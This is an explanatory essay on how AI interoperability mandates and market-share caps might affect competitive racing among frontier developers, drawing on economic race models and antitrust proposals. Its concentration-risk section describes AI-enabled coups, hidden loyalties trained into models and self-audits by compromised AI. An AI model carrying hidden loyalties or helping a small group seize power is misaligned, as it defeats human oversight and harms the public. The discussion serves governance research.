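# Would Interoperability Mandates and Market-Share Caps Slow or Speed Up the Race to Build Advanced AI?

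## The two policies and the risks they are meant to reduce

Interoperability mandates and market-share caps are competition policies that governments could apply to the companies building advanced AI. An interoperability mandate legally requires a provider to let rivals' products connect to its own, or to let customers move their data and tools elsewhere. A market-share cap legally limits the share of users, transactions, revenue or computing power that one firm may hold. Regulators of banks and payment services have used versions of both. In AI, the argument for them is that a few firms may come to control a technology that everyone else depends on. The worry is how they would affect the race, in which developers gain from reaching a capability before their rivals.

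Suppose that one provider serves 45 per cent of a country's AI customers. The regulator can order it to let customers take their files when they leave and let rivals connect to its products. Or the regulator can forbid it to take new customers until its share falls to 30 per cent. Either way, some business goes to the companies behind it, and the regulator has to guess how they will respond. The company in second place may decide that winning is now worth less and slow down, or it may decide that it can win after all and start its next training run early, using chips taken from its safety team.

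### Four duties under one name

People who write about AI competition use "interoperability" for at least four different duties.

The mildest interoperability mandate is portability. A customer who has used one assistant for two years has built up conversations, preferences and uploaded files there. Requiring the provider to export these in a form that a rival can read lowers the switching cost, which is the money, time or quality a customer loses by changing provider.

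Common technical interfaces matter more to businesses. A company usually reaches an AI model through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program uses to send requests to another. If every provider accepts the same commands, the company can change models with little rewriting, or send each request to whichever model is cheapest at the time. Korinek and Vipra (2024) suggest common API standards for this reason in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics working paper on the structure of the AI market. They also favor aggregators that sell access to several providers for one flat fee, because separate subscriptions discourage customers from using several competing providers at once (multi-homing).

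A duty of non-discriminatory access concerns who may buy, and on what terms. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to its GPT-4 model, which put those firms ahead of their competitors. Korinek and Vipra draw a remedy from American public utility law, under which similar customers pay the same price for similar services. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal from Vanderbilt University, also focuses on the market for foundation models, the large general models on which other firms build applications, because innovation in applications depends on the health of that market.

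The most demanding duty is to share capability findings or model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Korinek and Vipra discuss compulsory disclosure of research results and model designs as a way to let lagging developers catch up. They caution that open release stops being feasible once a model poses severe risks.

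These duties could have quite different effects on a race. Portability and common interfaces move customers between developers without changing the quality of anyone's models. Sharing weights can bring a developer that is six months behind up to the leader's level in a day. The European Commission, CMA, US Department of Justice and FTC endorsed interoperability among AI products, services and "their inputs" in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024), and promised to closely scrutinize any claim that it harms privacy or security. Their wording does not make clear which of these duties they meant.

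### What a share cap counts

If no firm may hold more than a share *c* of the market, serving the whole market takes at least 1/*c* firms, rounded up. Under a 30 per cent cap, three firms can serve at most 90 per cent of the market, so a fourth must serve the rest. A 25 per cent cap also requires four firms, all of equal size, and a 20 per cent cap requires five. If only three companies can build a first-rate model, a 30 per cent cap means that a tenth of the market must use a worse one, go without, or wait for another company to enter.

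The effect of a market-share cap depends largely on what the regulator counts. If it counts users, a student with a free account counts the same as a bank that sends millions of requests, and the regulator must decide whether a person who uses three assistants counts once or three times.

A cap on revenue doesn't cover models that developers give away, as Meta did with its Llama series. The rule would also have to specify whose revenue counts. Korinek and Vipra reproduce figures showing that OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft had 30 per cent, but Microsoft was selling OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Under a 30 per cent cap on sellers, OpenAI would have had to give up nine percentage points of market share. If the cap had applied to whoever made the underlying model, OpenAI's share would have been 69 per cent, and it would have had to shed more than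 half its business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, gives annual revenue rates for late 2026 of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. For Anthropic to fit under a 30 per cent cap, the whole market would have to bring in at least $270 billion a year.

Computing power is the measure closest to capability, because developers use it to train models as well as to serve customers. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Their average share is about 22 per cent, so a 30 per cent cap might restrict one of them or none. Because owners of chips rent them out, the law would also have to decide whether rented capacity counts towards the owner's share or the renter's.

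Caps also differ in what they forbid. A limit on mergers stops a firm from exceeding the cap through acquisitions but lets it win as many customers as it can. A limit on growth, such as India's 30 per cent cap on payment apps, applies however the firm gained its share, so a firm that reaches the cap must turn people away. Merger limits are relevant to AI, where large incumbents frequently buy start-ups, according to the OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026). They are also easy to avoid. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, without formally buying the company.

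Nobody appears to have formally proposed a legal cap on AI developers' market share. Neither the 2024 joint statement nor Korinek and Vipra's list of remedies, which runs from data sharing to merger review, includes one. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, sets three goals: more competition among providers of computing power, a level playing field for producing models and applications, and open distribution channels. *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, covers access to data, terms for buying chips, access to open models, and barriers to switching. The nearest thing to a cap in writing on AI risk is a rule that armed forces should buy their AI from several suppliers, which limits a supplier's share of only one customer's purchases. For now the cap is mainly an idea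 from payments that people apply to AI by analogy.

### The frontier in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Around four companies met that description in November 2026, though their order varies between rankings. Google held the top three places for the week of 16 to 22 November on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers from two models, with Meta fourth and Anthropic seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models do better on standardised tests than in such votes; on the firm Artificial Analysis's test-based index, Google led Anthropic by 60 points to 59 in the first week of the month. Parekh's comparison of 26 November has Anthropic and OpenAI level.

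These gaps are small. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a model that leads by Δ points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of votes. Google's best model had 1527 points and Anthropic's had 1503, so voters should prefer Google's answer about 53 times in 100, and still only about 56 times in 100 against the best Chinese model, which ranked 22nd with 1488 points. But votes reflect taste as much as ability, and the research group Epoch AI finds a wider gap in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Epoch AI also finds that models with downloadable weights have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

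The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives a larger number. It counts developers at the "economic frontier", meaning those that offer the best performance available at a given price, and finds that they rose from two to eight in three years. A cheap model of middling ability can qualify, so the count covers American and Chinese firms with a competitive product, several of which are not frontier developers in the sense above. Eight developers are more than enough to meet a 30 per cent cap, but the four companies at the frontier of capability could meet it only if each held at least a tenth of the market.

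Leads among AI models have become short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. That count is of models, so it rises even when a company replaces its own leading model. Globaia, a dashboard built on Epoch's data, shows 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4, or one every few months. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers' unreleased models may be further apart or closer together.

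It is uncertain whether the field will stay this crowded. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper, in September 2023, described a market with one clear leader. Only fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra called competition fierce. They still see forces that could leave only one or two firms in the market. Training a frontier model is a huge fixed cost, which had been growing about threefold a year, while serving one more customer costs little. As the fixed cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. The market is growing too, and they do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than the cost of training. Customers are slow to switch, which protects whoever is ahead. Data from users also helps the leader somewhat, though less than in search engines or social networks, and the economist Joshua Gans has shown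 that laggards can gain more from data than leaders if its returns diminish quickly enough.

Korinek and Vipra describe a force peculiar to AI, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. If further progress does not get harder too quickly, its lead grows by itself. In that case, a market in which first place changes every few months could tip towards a single dominant company with little warning. Markets further up the supply chain are already concentrated. According to figures cited by the OECD, in 2023 three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for chips used to train AI.

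### Concentration risks

Concentration risk is the harm that can follow when one or a few firms control a critical technology. In competition law, the usual concern is high prices, but researchers who study AI alignment and governance worry about worse harms.

The gravest risk is a seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that coups have failed because these people refused. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove that check. Leaders of a state could make such systems loyal to themselves, or the head of an AI company could train hidden loyalties into models that the army later buys. A small group could also keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself. This last route depends most on market structure, because it requires a large gap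 between the best systems and everyone else's. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone delivers three years' worth of progress at recent rates. In that scenario, a four-month lead, which is ordinary today, would be enormous.

More developers would narrow the gap between companies, but not the gap within a company between people with full access to its models and everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and use it for their own ends. This could happen as easily at a company with 20 per cent of the customers as at one with 60. Davidson and colleagues accept that the danger would still be serious with several leading projects, though they think it would be much higher with only one.

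Dispersal does not automatically help either. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) considers a digital version of the old practice of dividing armed forces so that no commander can seize the state. It concludes that this works only if no single coalition can disable every path to recovery. Four AI providers renting from one cloud company would fail that test. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking, argues that dispersal can itself be dangerous, because smaller groups can disrupt a government as rivals and then open models match such abilities. This objection applies most strongly to sharing model weights and hardly at all to a duty to export chat histories.

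Lock-in is the worry that a temporary lead becomes permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company at the frontier could file patents at an unprecedented scale, or use its brief influence to shape regulation in its favour. Davidson and colleagues add that it could buy up chips or sabotage rivals' training runs, and that AI systems could go on pursuing the goals of whoever took power long after that person would otherwise have lost it. Antitrust law can undo an ordinary monopoly well after it forms, but there may be no remedy for an AI lead once it is locked in. This is the best reason for considering market-share caps while companies are still overtaking one another.

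A dominant developer would also be hard to audit. If one company's models are far ahead, outside auditors lack the expertise and AI tools to find a hidden loyalty in them. An audit by the company's own AI systems is weak evidence, since those systems may have the same loyalty. Several developers of similar ability could supply systems to monitor one another.

Another risk is that the same flaw spreads across an economy because many decision-makers use one algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this idea in 2021 by showing that a scoring rule can look best to each employer or lender separately and still leave everyone worse off when they all adopt it, because they then make the same mistakes. Researchers use the term outcome homogenization when separate systems keep rejecting the same people.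 In security, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that defects in a large model can pass unnoticed to every smaller model that developers distil from it (train on its outputs).

The evidence that more providers would mean fewer shared failures is weaker than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Agreement was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company on that set, and nearly seven points higher on a larger one. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. The researchers also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top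 quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. Around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the twentieth power) if the rankings had been independent.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put the point in a formula. Let σ² be the variance of one model's error and ρ the average correlation between the errors of different models. The variance of the average error across *N* models is then

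(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. The team gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and estimated σ² at 0.021 and the floor ρσ² at 0.010. On those numbers, going from one model to four equally used ones cuts the variance by 39 per cent, going to eight cuts it by 46, and no number of models can cut it by more than about 52. The four firms that a 30 per cent cap requires would therefore achieve most of the possible reduction. Two models' capability significantly affected how alike they behaved, but whether they shared a provider did not. Seven models make only 21 pairs, however, so the test could easily have missed a small provider effect like the one that Kim and colleagues found. Both teams find that models become more alike as they improve.

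### Racing as a separate risk

Racing can do harm even in a market with no concentration. Safety investment, meaning the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer spends on making models safe instead of more capable, delays the next model. Two months of extra tests would give rivals time to catch up, and the median model leads for only seven weeks. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may push developers to cut corners on safety research for this reason. They also note that OpenAI repeatedly released updates shortly after a rival displaced it from the top of a public leaderboard, as Google did in August 2024. This is evidence that rivals influence release dates, but it does not show whether testing suffered.

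The remedies for concentration and for racing conflict. A single developer with a long lead can stop to test its systems without being overtaken, but nobody outside can check what it is doing or stop it from misusing them. Several well-matched developers can check one another, but none can stop alone without falling behind. Davidson and colleagues concede that merging AI development into one project could reduce racing, free resources for safety and make models harder to steal, but they advise against it unless other dangers make it necessary. Korinek and Vipra are more willing to give up competition if AI becomes seriously dangerous. In that case, they write, the goal of a competitive market may have to give way to safety. The disagreement is partly about whether a takeover by the people who control the best systems is more likely than an accident with a system released too soon.

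Interoperability mandates and market-share caps both push towards a crowded market, with more developers and smaller gaps between them. But they also change the prize, the extra value that only the winner of a race gets. A 30 per cent cap keeps a fourth developer in business, but it also stops the leading developer from ever serving more than 30 per cent of the market.

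## The case that opening the market would slow the race

Developers have less reason to rush if winning the race is worth less. People who want to open the AI market also argue that customers who can easily switch can abandon companies whose products are unsafe, and that spreading control over many companies is a safeguard in itself. Hardly anyone makes all three arguments together. Economists who model races say little about interoperability, and most of the lawyers who propose access rules for AI are more concerned with start-ups than with how fast AI is developed.

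### When being first pays too well

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the first argument with two firms and two periods. Each firm has a finished AI system that is unsafe with probability λ. In the first period, each firm can release its system or hold it back for testing. Release shows for certain whether the system is safe. Tests never flag a safe system, but they catch an unsafe one only with probability β.

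A firm with a safe system and the market to itself earns 1 per period. A firm that releases an unsafe system on its own pays *L* for the damage, and if this happens in the first period, it withdraws the system before the second. Society loses *D*, which may be far more than *L*. The two systems tend to be safe or unsafe together because developers build them in similar ways, and ρ measures this similarity from 0 to 1. Deploying before a rival also brings a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in customers or data. If one firm releases a safe system and the other follows a period later, the first firm keeps a share *k* of the market, which is more than half.

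Suppose that tests are perfect (β = 1), so that an early release teaches nobody anything that a test would have missed. Choi and colleagues look at cases in which releasing an untested system loses money on average. Two firms acting together would then always wait, but competing firms may not. Each weighs an expected loss against a possible gain:

loss from releasing untested = λ*L* − (1 − λ)

gain from going first = *P* × (*k* − ½)

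*P* is the probability that both systems are safe, which equals (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), and the two periods count equally. If the gain exceeds the loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. The result is a race to the bottom, in which both firms release early although they would earn more if neither did. If the gain is smaller than the loss but more than half of it, a firm releases early only when it expects its rival to do the same, because two firms that release together split the loss. Fear of missing out can then start a race that neither firm wants. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

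An example shows how much depends on *k*. If λ is 55 per cent, *L* is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.10, and both systems are safe about 33 per cent of the time. If the early firm keeps 90 per cent of the market, the gain from going first is 0.13, and a firm's expected profits over the two periods are as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.287 | 0.156 |
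| **Firm releases early** | 0.317 | 0.237 |

Releasing early is better in both columns, so both firms do it, and each ends up with 0.237 when it could have had 0.287. If the early firm keeps only 75 per cent, the gain falls to 0.08 and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. At 60 per cent the gain is 0.03 and both wait. (A 55 per cent chance of disaster sounds absurd, but it follows from setting liability at only one period's profit. With liability at nine times that, an untested release starts to lose money once the risk passes 10 per cent.)

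The first-mover advantage is a problem because each firm will take a risk to get it, even though it only moves customers from one firm to the other and adds nothing to their joint profit. As *k* falls towards one half, the gain from going first disappears, and each firm's best choice becomes the one the two would make together.

Technical similarity between firms also makes a head start more valuable. A head start is worth most against a rival that will still be there in the second period, and if a firm's own system is safe, a similar rival's system probably is too. With *k* at 75 per cent, raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 lifts the gain from 0.08 to 0.11, which turns a possible race into a certain one. Lowering ρ to zero cuts the gain to just over 0.05, which is still barely enough for fear of missing out to make a race possible. More varied technology helps, but in this example it does not rule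 out a race by itself.

When tests are imperfect, firms can also make the opposite mistake and wait too long. An early release may reveal a problem that tests missed, and if the two systems are alike, the rival learns from it too. Each firm would therefore prefer that the other release early. Suppose two systems have identical risks, tests catch 72 per cent of unsafe systems, *k* is 75 per cent and liability is 1. For values of λ between about 62 and 66 per cent, neither firm releases early, although they would earn more together if at least one did. Cutting the first-mover advantage makes this kind of waiting more likely. That would be a drawback of the policy for an ordinary product, but when the harm to society is very large and the two periods count about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society is best off if nobody releases early, even if the firms earn less.

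### Few tools for the job

Choi and colleagues do not test interoperability mandates or market-share caps. Both policies would presumably lower *k*, but they would affect different parts of it. The paper traces first-mover advantage to the forces that Korinek and Vipra describe: user data, switching costs, the intelligence feedback loop and the rising cost of training. Portability lowers switching costs and perhaps gives rivals some of the data, but it does not affect the feedback loop or the cost of training. A cap limits the leader's share of customers, whatever the source of its advantage, but does not remove the leader's head start in research.

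Liability has to come first in any case. In the simplest version of the model, a firm's incentives match society's when *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*), where *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. If liability is much lower than that, competition may not be the problem. For example, if the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, an untested release makes money on average unless the firm expects to pay more than 99 times one period's profit if disaster strikes. A monopolist that expected to pay less than that would also release at once, whatever the value of *k*.

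Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantage and technical similarity between models once liability is set properly. They suggest public support for open-weight models, and more chips and data for academic researchers. Supporting open-weight models could partly undermine the goal of reducing similarity, because models built from the same weights will have more similar flaws.

They write that policymakers "may have limited instruments" to change these features of the market, especially since fear of missing out makes races possible under a much wider range of conditions. In such cases they turn to direct regulation of risky releases, and give the EU's AI Act as an example. So although this paper best explains why a smaller first-mover advantage would slow a race, it does not conclude that competition policy should be used to slow one. It also leaves out safety investment, as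 they acknowledge, and its firms decide when to release finished systems, not how fast to build them.

An extension of the model bears more directly on interoperability because it lets competition cut prices. Thinner margins weaken each firm's incentive to release early. In some cases they weaken the firms' joint incentive even more, which widens the range of conditions that count as a race to the bottom. That range widens because the benchmark is the firms' joint profit. If society instead wants no firm to release early, the relevant effect is that each firm has less incentive to do so.

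### Sharing the winnings

A more pessimistic model makes an even stronger case for shrinking the prize. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The system is worth *V* if it is safe, which happens with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*, including the one that held back. Deployment costs *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

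leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected damage from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player therefore races whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But the leader benefits from deployment only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, in which rational players race even though they expect a net loss if they win.

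Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, each player loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. The race starts once the system is worth 1.25, but deploying it has a negative expected value until it is worth 6.25. If each player would lose 40 instead, the race still starts at 1.25, but deployment has a negative expected value until the system is worth 11.25.

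The result depends on taking the rival's move as given. Tan contrasts it with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a large enough shared danger does sustain cooperation. Tan argues that their result applies before a race begins, but not once it has started.

Sharing the prize eliminates the suicide region only if the shares are nearly equal. In the original example, where the loss from a catastrophe is 20, giving the follower 20 per cent of the prize moves the start of the race only from 1.25 to about 2.1. The region disappears when the follower gets 44 per cent. If the loss is 200, the follower needs 49 per cent. An equal split always works because there is then nothing to gain by leading. In a market with two firms, a 50 per cent cap would split the customers equally. But the winner in Tan's model also gets military and political dominance, which a cap on sales would not divide.

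An equal split also does not help with developers who race because they distrust their rivals, since a smaller prize would not remove that motive. Tan adds a "saviour premium", equal to *D* times the difference between how safe a player thinks its own system is and how safe it thinks its rival's is. With *D* at 20, a developer that believes its system is five percentage points more likely to be safe values going first at 1 for that reason alone, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers most worried about disaster may have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

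Tan also considers making the leader post a bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The bond would have to be 2*D*, twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, to align the leader's interest with society's, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much if the catastrophe were global. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on the same model and proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the surplus from the race to speed up safety research.

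The best-known plan for sharing the prize is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Developers would promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI, primarily for the sake of fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of AI races to test whether it would also make developers more careful. In that model, developers gain safety by giving up speed, and the more they would mind losing, the less speed they give up. A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, because most of the money goes to the same causes whoever wins.

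The effect can be large. Consider a race in which the leader is modestly ahead, developers think a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster, and they value a dollar given to the chosen causes at 70 cents. Without pledges, the winner's system has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If all the developers pledge about 68 per cent of the winnings, the leader chooses full safety, which makes the prize certain. Its expected payoff roughly doubles, from 0.40 to 0.80, even though it gives up most of the prize.

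Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from signing the pledge when the race is most dangerous. They suggest making the pledge binding only if every competitor signs, so that no developer loses by signing first. They also find that developers rarely want to withdraw after they learn who is ahead. The pledge's weak point is enforcement, because a company that had just made a windfall from transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts responsible for collecting the money.

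Unlike either competition policy, the clause shrinks the prize without bringing in more developers or helping laggards catch up, which is an advantage for anyone worried about speed. But it is a voluntary promise about profits that may never come, while regulators could impose a mandate or a cap on existing sales.

### Customers who can leave

The second argument relies on buyers. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, an essay for the Civitas Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that a competitive market will reward safer and better-aligned products if buyers understand the risks and have a varied range of models to choose from. Companies choosing between two equally capable models would then prefer the safer one. Frazier suggests that business leaders may already be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason. He expects insurers and company boards to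 ask about risk before signing contracts, and he thinks disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 will help them.

Frazier admits that the market does not yet offer enough variety, since OpenAI has about 60 per cent of the consumer market. Interoperability mandates would help, because a choice of models is of little use to a customer who cannot easily switch. Frazier instead proposes public datasets, joint research on problems such as alignment, and public computing centres.

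Frazier's evidence comes mostly from other industries. Under Western Union's near-monopoly, a ten-word telegram in the United States cost 38 cents, while 25 cents bought twenty words in England, about a third of the price per word. Critics also complained that Western Union neglected its network. But these are problems that customers notice, and Frazier offers no figures on buyers who changed AI provider over safety.

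The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, which customers can't easily judge from a developer's record. Suppose a company puts a thousand questions to each of two models, one of which is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent. It will see about 50 mistakes from one and 20 from the other, and it can switch within a week. Now suppose one developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and the other has a 0.1 per cent chance. After five years there is about a 95 per cent chance that neither has caused one, in which case their records would look the same even though one developer is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe in any year.

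Better information would only partly solve this problem. A customer who knew both figures would still have little reason to pay for the safer developer. If a catastrophe would harm a hundred million people equally, a customer who switches pays the full cost of switching but receives a hundred-millionth of the benefit. Business buyers have more at stake when an incident can be traced to them, as when an AI agent leaks their clients' data. Frazier's insurers and boards may well be effective in those cases. But business buyers have much less reason to worry about a thief who steals a model's weights from its developer and uses them against strangers.

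Customer discipline is extreme in the model from Choi and colleagues. A firm whose system turns out to be unsafe loses all its business, and a rival with a safe system takes the whole market. The firms in the example above still race, because the punishment comes only after the disaster and the firm loses *L* while society loses *D*. Customers who can leave will probably make AI products more reliable in ordinary use, but we have little reason to expect them to prevent rare disasters.

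### Equal access and dispersed control

Neutrality rules would open the market at a different point, by stopping developers from using their models against companies that depend on them. The main example in *AI Neutrality* is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran by default on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025, reporters learned that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice before cutting off its access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own coding assistant to sell. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and another company eventually bought what was left of Windsurf.

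Under the proposed rule, a developer that sells access to its models would have to treat similar customers alike in access, speed, price and quality, and could not favour its own applications. It could still charge more for faster service and turn customers away for unlawful activity or security risks. The proposal recommends an act of Congress over action by the Federal Trade Commission, which would probably end in court. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the same case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, written for the Brookings Institution. They would also forbid developers to use customers' data to build copycat products. They note that Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans similar conduct by large platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

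Neither proposal is meant to slow the race, but neutrality would reduce the reward for winning it. The developer of the best model could no longer use control over access to win the markets for coding, legal and medical software too. It would keep the income from the model itself, and payments for access to models reached $37 billion in 2025. That income might grow, because the developer would also have to sell access to companies whose applications compete with its own.

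*AI Neutrality* also explains why first place may remain attractive even when leads are short. It describes the market as a possible "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months and may use it to gain lasting control. If developers believe this, a seven-week lead could still be worth a great deal to them.

The broader antimonopoly case concerns who holds power. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) would use the law of networks, platforms and utilities, along with industrial policy, cooperative governance and public options (government services offered alongside private ones). Their policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, warns that concentration in AI can threaten national security and resilience as well as harm users. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and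 Governing AI in the Public Interest* uses railways, telecommunications and utilities as precedents for non-discrimination and interoperability rules.

Dispersed control might also slow the race by making defeat less frightening. Tan's players rush because the loser gets nothing and has no say in what follows. A developer or government that expected to stay independent after coming second could test for longer. This works only if control stays dispersed after someone builds a far more powerful system, which a rule that divides up today's customers cannot guarantee.

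Frazier makes a more modest case for spreading AI development across many companies. He argues that a few large companies can capture their regulators more easily than many can, and that a decentralised market can at least correct its mistakes. He concedes that having many companies at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control over AI and theft of model weights. He would accept that risk because he is certain that the alternative is stagnation under a few protected firms.

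## The case that more developers would make the race faster and less safe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, warns that firms that delay releases for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious ones. That danger grows with the number of rivals. If each rival independently has a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading developer during such a delay, the leader loses first place about half the time against three rivals and about two-thirds of the time against five. Policies that keep struggling developers in business could therefore make every developer less careful, including the leader. The models by Choi and colleagues and by Tan cannot show the effect of adding rivals, because each has only two players.

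### Skill, risk and the number of teams

The argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. The journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success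 as bad as a disaster.

Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ, so a higher μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest when μ is 1, but only a sixth as much when μ is 6.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made its own system more dangerous for nothing. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), which gives

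probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

An extra team raises the risk here because it lowers everyone's chance of winning, and a team that will probably lose has little reason to keep its own system safe. With μ and *e* both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 with three, 75 with four and 80 with five. Each further team adds less risk than the one before. On this formula, a policy that kept four developers in a market that would otherwise have shrunk to two would raise the probability of disaster by 25 percentage points, compared with 5 for a policy that added a fifth developer to an existing four.

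A smaller prize may not slow the race if it comes with more developers, because risk in the formula depends on *e* multiplied by *n*. Bova and colleagues, who apply the model to firms, suggest that a firm may mind a rival's victory less if first-mover advantage is weak, so a market-share cap might well reduce *e*. But a cap that increases the number of developers from three to four has to reduce enmity by a quarter to keep the risk the same.

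These results change when teams have information about their rivals. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/*e*. Above that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer in capability, so the average lead, μ/(*n* + 1), shrinks.

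If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that gamble. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. An extra team makes every team of a given skill less careful, but it also makes it more likely that the winner is skilled enough not to need the gamble. When skill counts for enough, the second effect is larger and an extra team lowers the risk. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

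| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

The reversal happens only with a technology where cutting corners gains little, and only when teams do not know how their rivals are doing. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow did not remember one another's capabilities.

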